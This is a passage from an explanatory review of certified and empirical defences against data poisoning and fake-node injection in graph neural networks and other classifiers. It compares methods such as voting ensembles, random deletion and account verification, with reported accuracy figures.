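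The attacker in these tests knew the genuine training data, the test data and the training method. When the defender switched to another loss function or training algorithm, the loss-based filter greatly reduced the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four defences.

A GAN learns a much more detailed picture of genuine data than an average does. Koh and colleagues doubt that this makes it a better filter, because even a perfect model of the genuine distribution can leave an attacker room to distort the data's statistics. Suppose each account has 10,000 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. Genuine accounts then lie about 100 from the centre, in all directions. An attacker can place every fake at that distance in the same direction, and each will be exactly as probable as a typical genuine account. If 3% of all accounts are fake, the average moves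 by 3, three times the standard deviation of a single feature. Testing the whole batch together would still reveal the attack, because the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 292.

### Limiting the influence of each point

Koh and colleagues' attacks exploit the loss function as well as the filters. Ordinary loss functions let a single badly fitted point count for much more than one error. If training could minimise the number of errors directly, each poisoned point would count as at most one error, so poison equal to 3% of the genuine data could add at most three percentage points to the error on the genuine training data. On Enron, the attack added 21 points to the test error. But minimising errors directly is computationally hard. Capping the loss for each point is easier, but may let an attacker steer training towards a poor solution.

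Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights more heavily, generally made the attacks in Koh and colleagues' tests more harmful when the defender filtered by distance from the class average. Regularisation limits how far any one point can move a model, but it also made the model less able to fit both the genuine and poisoned points, so it fitted the genuine ones worse.

Voting limits the influence of poisoned data more reliably. Levine and Feizi's method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. Each poisoned example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 36 of 50 classifiers vote for class A and 13 for class B, an attacker who switches 11 votes from A to B still loses by 25 to 24. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and the poison looks perfectly genuine.

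The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test items that the system classifies correctly and provably would still classify correctly under any attack of a given size. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10 achieve a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels. That is less than 1% of the 50,000 training images, whereas pGAN's tests used poisoning rates of 4% to 40%. The defence can never tolerate more changes than half the number of classifiers, and adding classifiers leaves each with less data. Large training sets therefore help this defence, as they did against pGAN.

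The defender can split the data by account instead of by example. Each account can then affect at most one vote, however much data it submits.

### One vote for each fake node

Splitting a graph is harder because a fake node with ten links might affect ten subgraphs. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by treating each link as two one-way links. A fixed rule assigns each node to one subgraph, where it can send messages to its neighbours. In all the other subgraphs it can only receive them. A fake node can therefore change only one subgraph's vote, whatever its features and however many links it has.

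Li and colleagues' system, PGNNCert, trains a separate GNN on each subgraph, so training took up to 50 or 60 times as much computation in their experiments, although the GNNs can train in parallel. With 50 subgraphs, clean accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on the citation graph Cora-ML and from 86% to 85% on PubMed, and did not fall on Citeseer or a graph of Amazon products. They also applied it to CIFAR-10 images, converted into graphs of small image regions. Clean accuracy on these was 64%, while certified accuracy was 50% when an attacker could make three changes and 11% when an attacker could make five.

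The guarantee assumes that the fake nodes have no training labels. Every GNN trains on all the labelled nodes, so a labelled fake could influence every vote. If a marketplace labels accounts as honest when nobody has reported them after a waiting period, patient attackers would get their fake accounts labelled too.

In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) use the same division against evasion. A single trained GNN classifies the same node in every subgraph, and each result counts as a vote. They report certified accuracy of about 70% when an attacker changes a total of 200 nodes and links.

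### Random deletion

Another way to limit a fake node's influence is to delete parts of the graph at random, classify what remains, repeat this many times, and take the most common answer. Whenever the deletions remove all of the attacker's links, that round's result is the same as it would have been without the attack. The more often this happens, the larger the attack the method can withstand.

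Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, developed the first such certificate for node injection. Earlier methods deleted only links, but theirs deletes both nodes and links. If an attacker adds ten fake nodes with five links each, deleting each link with 90% probability removes all 50 links in only 0.5% of the samples, while deleting each node with 90% probability removes all ten fakes in 35%. Against poisoning, they also retrain the classifier on each sample. Their guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on a finite number of samples, and it requires a limit on the number of links per fake node.

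The table compares results on Cora-ML, in per cent. The two groups used different set-ups, so only figures within a row are directly comparable.

| Defence | Attack covered | Accuracy of an ordinary GNN | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion, evasion | 10 fake nodes, 5 links each | 81.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Random deletion, poisoning | 10 fake nodes, 5 links each | 81.6 | 78.4 | 53.3 |
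| PGNNCert, 60 subgraphs, poisoning | 25 fake nodes, any number of links | 73 | 67.5 | 58.8 |

Against poisoning, the certified accuracy of random deletion fell to 12.5% with 40 fake nodes and 2.1% with 50. These figures are guarantees against the worst possible attack, and published attacks do much less harm. When Lai and colleagues ran an attack with HAO, the reward for resembling neighbours, 50 fake nodes reduced an ordinary GNN's accuracy from 81.6% to 76.4%. A milder version of random deletion, which certified nothing at that attack size, lost only about half a percentage point. Metattack, a standard poisoning method, made 40 changes and reduced PGNNCert's accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%. Neither attack was tailored to the defence it faced, so these results are weaker evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows they use voting.

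Recommender systems are harder to certify. Without an attack, an average of 21% of the top ten recommendations on MovieLens were correct. Lai and colleagues could guarantee only 8% with three fake users and 2% with ten, assuming each fake user rated at most ten films. AUSH, the attack that copies real users' profiles, used 50 fake users with 94 ratings each, which is more than either guarantee covers.

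These certificates also cover each target separately, as though the attacker could use every fake node against it alone. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) instead models an attacker who must use one set of fake nodes against many targets at once, which is closer to what GAFNC and similar attacks do.

### When ignoring the links is safer

A classifier that uses only a node's own features is immune to changed links and to fake nodes without training labels. A certificate for a GNN is therefore of little use if its certified accuracy is lower than this classifier's accuracy. Gosch and colleagues found this to be true of PGNNCert's certificates against changed links. The 53.3% that random deletion guarantees against poisoning may also be too low, since a classifier without links scored 61.8% on the related Cora graph in Chen and colleagues' tests of HAO.

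The way PGNNCert divides the graph helps explain its weakness. Cora-ML has 8,416 links, which become 16,832 one-way links. PGNNCert splits these among 60 subgraphs, so each subgraph has about 280, or one for every 11 nodes. Most nodes in a subgraph therefore have no neighbours to learn from. The GNNs' predictions agree largely because they all rely on the same node features, which makes the certificate look strong.

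Gosch and colleagues fill the gaps with synthetic data. To protect against false labels, they spread each part's few labels to neighbouring nodes, then train a GNN and add its most confident predictions as further labels. To protect against changed links, they train a GNN on each part and add links between nodes that it confidently places in the same class. Without the synthetic data, an ensemble of 80 GNNs trained on separate sets of labels had a clean accuracy close to 40% on Cora-ML, compared with 79% for a single GNN trained on all the labels. Adding the data typically raised clean accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and also improved certified accuracy.

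This method certifies labels and links among existing nodes, but not injected nodes. It also assumes that linked nodes tend to be similar (homophily), so it would suit a citation graph better than a network in which fraudsters deliberately link to honest users. Adding the synthetic links was too computationally demanding for large graphs such as ogbn-arxiv.

### The price of a fake account

Every certificate for node injection holds only up to a fixed number of fake nodes. Identity checks can make it more expensive to exceed that number. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that an attacker may need only a user account to add training data. If a certificate covers 25 fake accounts and each costs \$1 to create, an attacker must spend at least \$26 to change the result. If verification raises the price to \$20, the minimum becomes \$520. This could deter someone promoting a single cheap product,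 but not someone hiding a large fraud. Verification also inconveniences honest users and may turn some away.

Limiting what new accounts can do has a similar effect. *PEANUT* (2026) presents a node injection attack that needs no surrogate model. It reports that damage usually grows with the number of links the attacker can add, and that models which rely more on immediate neighbours are more vulnerable. An operator could therefore restrict how many links a new account may form, or give those links less weight until the account is older. Either measure would also make classifications of honest newcomers less accurate.

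Records of when data arrived can also help. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 defence by Cretu and others, which assumes that an attack occupies only short intervals of a long training period. An attacker can spread the fakes over several months, but then has to keep the attack going for longer. Defenders also need to protect the trusted data they use as the standard for honest behaviour, because poison there weakens every check based on that standard.

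### Training on generated attacks

Defenders can run the same generators as attackers and train on the output. Against evasion, they train the victim model this way, which is called adversarial training. This helps against similar attacks but often fails once the attacker retrains the generator, as with MalGAN, or changes method. For example, the images Song and colleagues generated usually fooled classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes.

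Poisoning is harder to train against because its effect depends on the entire training set. Koh and colleagues write that no equivalent of adversarial training exists for poisoning. A defender can still train a separate detector on generated poison, but has no reason to assume that the next attacker's data will resemble that poison.

*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that many graph defences fail because they look for a single property that distinguishes malicious links, such as a lack of similarity between neighbours. An attacker who knows this can constrain the attack so that its links don't show that property. HAO did this against similarity-based defences, while CANA's results against GNNGuard and FLAG were less consistent.

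*GPromptShield* describes work by Li and others that trains a detector on links generated by attacks, without choosing in advance which property to check. This assumes that malicious links come from a different distribution than genuine ones. A generator trained to match the genuine distribution reduces that difference, so the detector has less to learn from as the camouflage improves. A fair test would use links from an attack that the detector never saw in training, and would let the attacker optimise against the detector.

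A defender can also use a generator to produce more genuine-looking data. *RGDM* (2026) uses a diffusion model to add synthetic structure to a graph before training a GNN. Most tests of such defences attack the graph first and then apply the defence. *RGDM* also tests an attacker who knows about the defence and alters the graph with Metattack, at a perturbation rate of 25%, after the diffusion model has finished. The synthetic structure still made the GNN more robust. This does not test the case where camouflaged fake nodes are already present when the diffusion model learns what genuine structure looks like, and the model might then reproduce their patterns.
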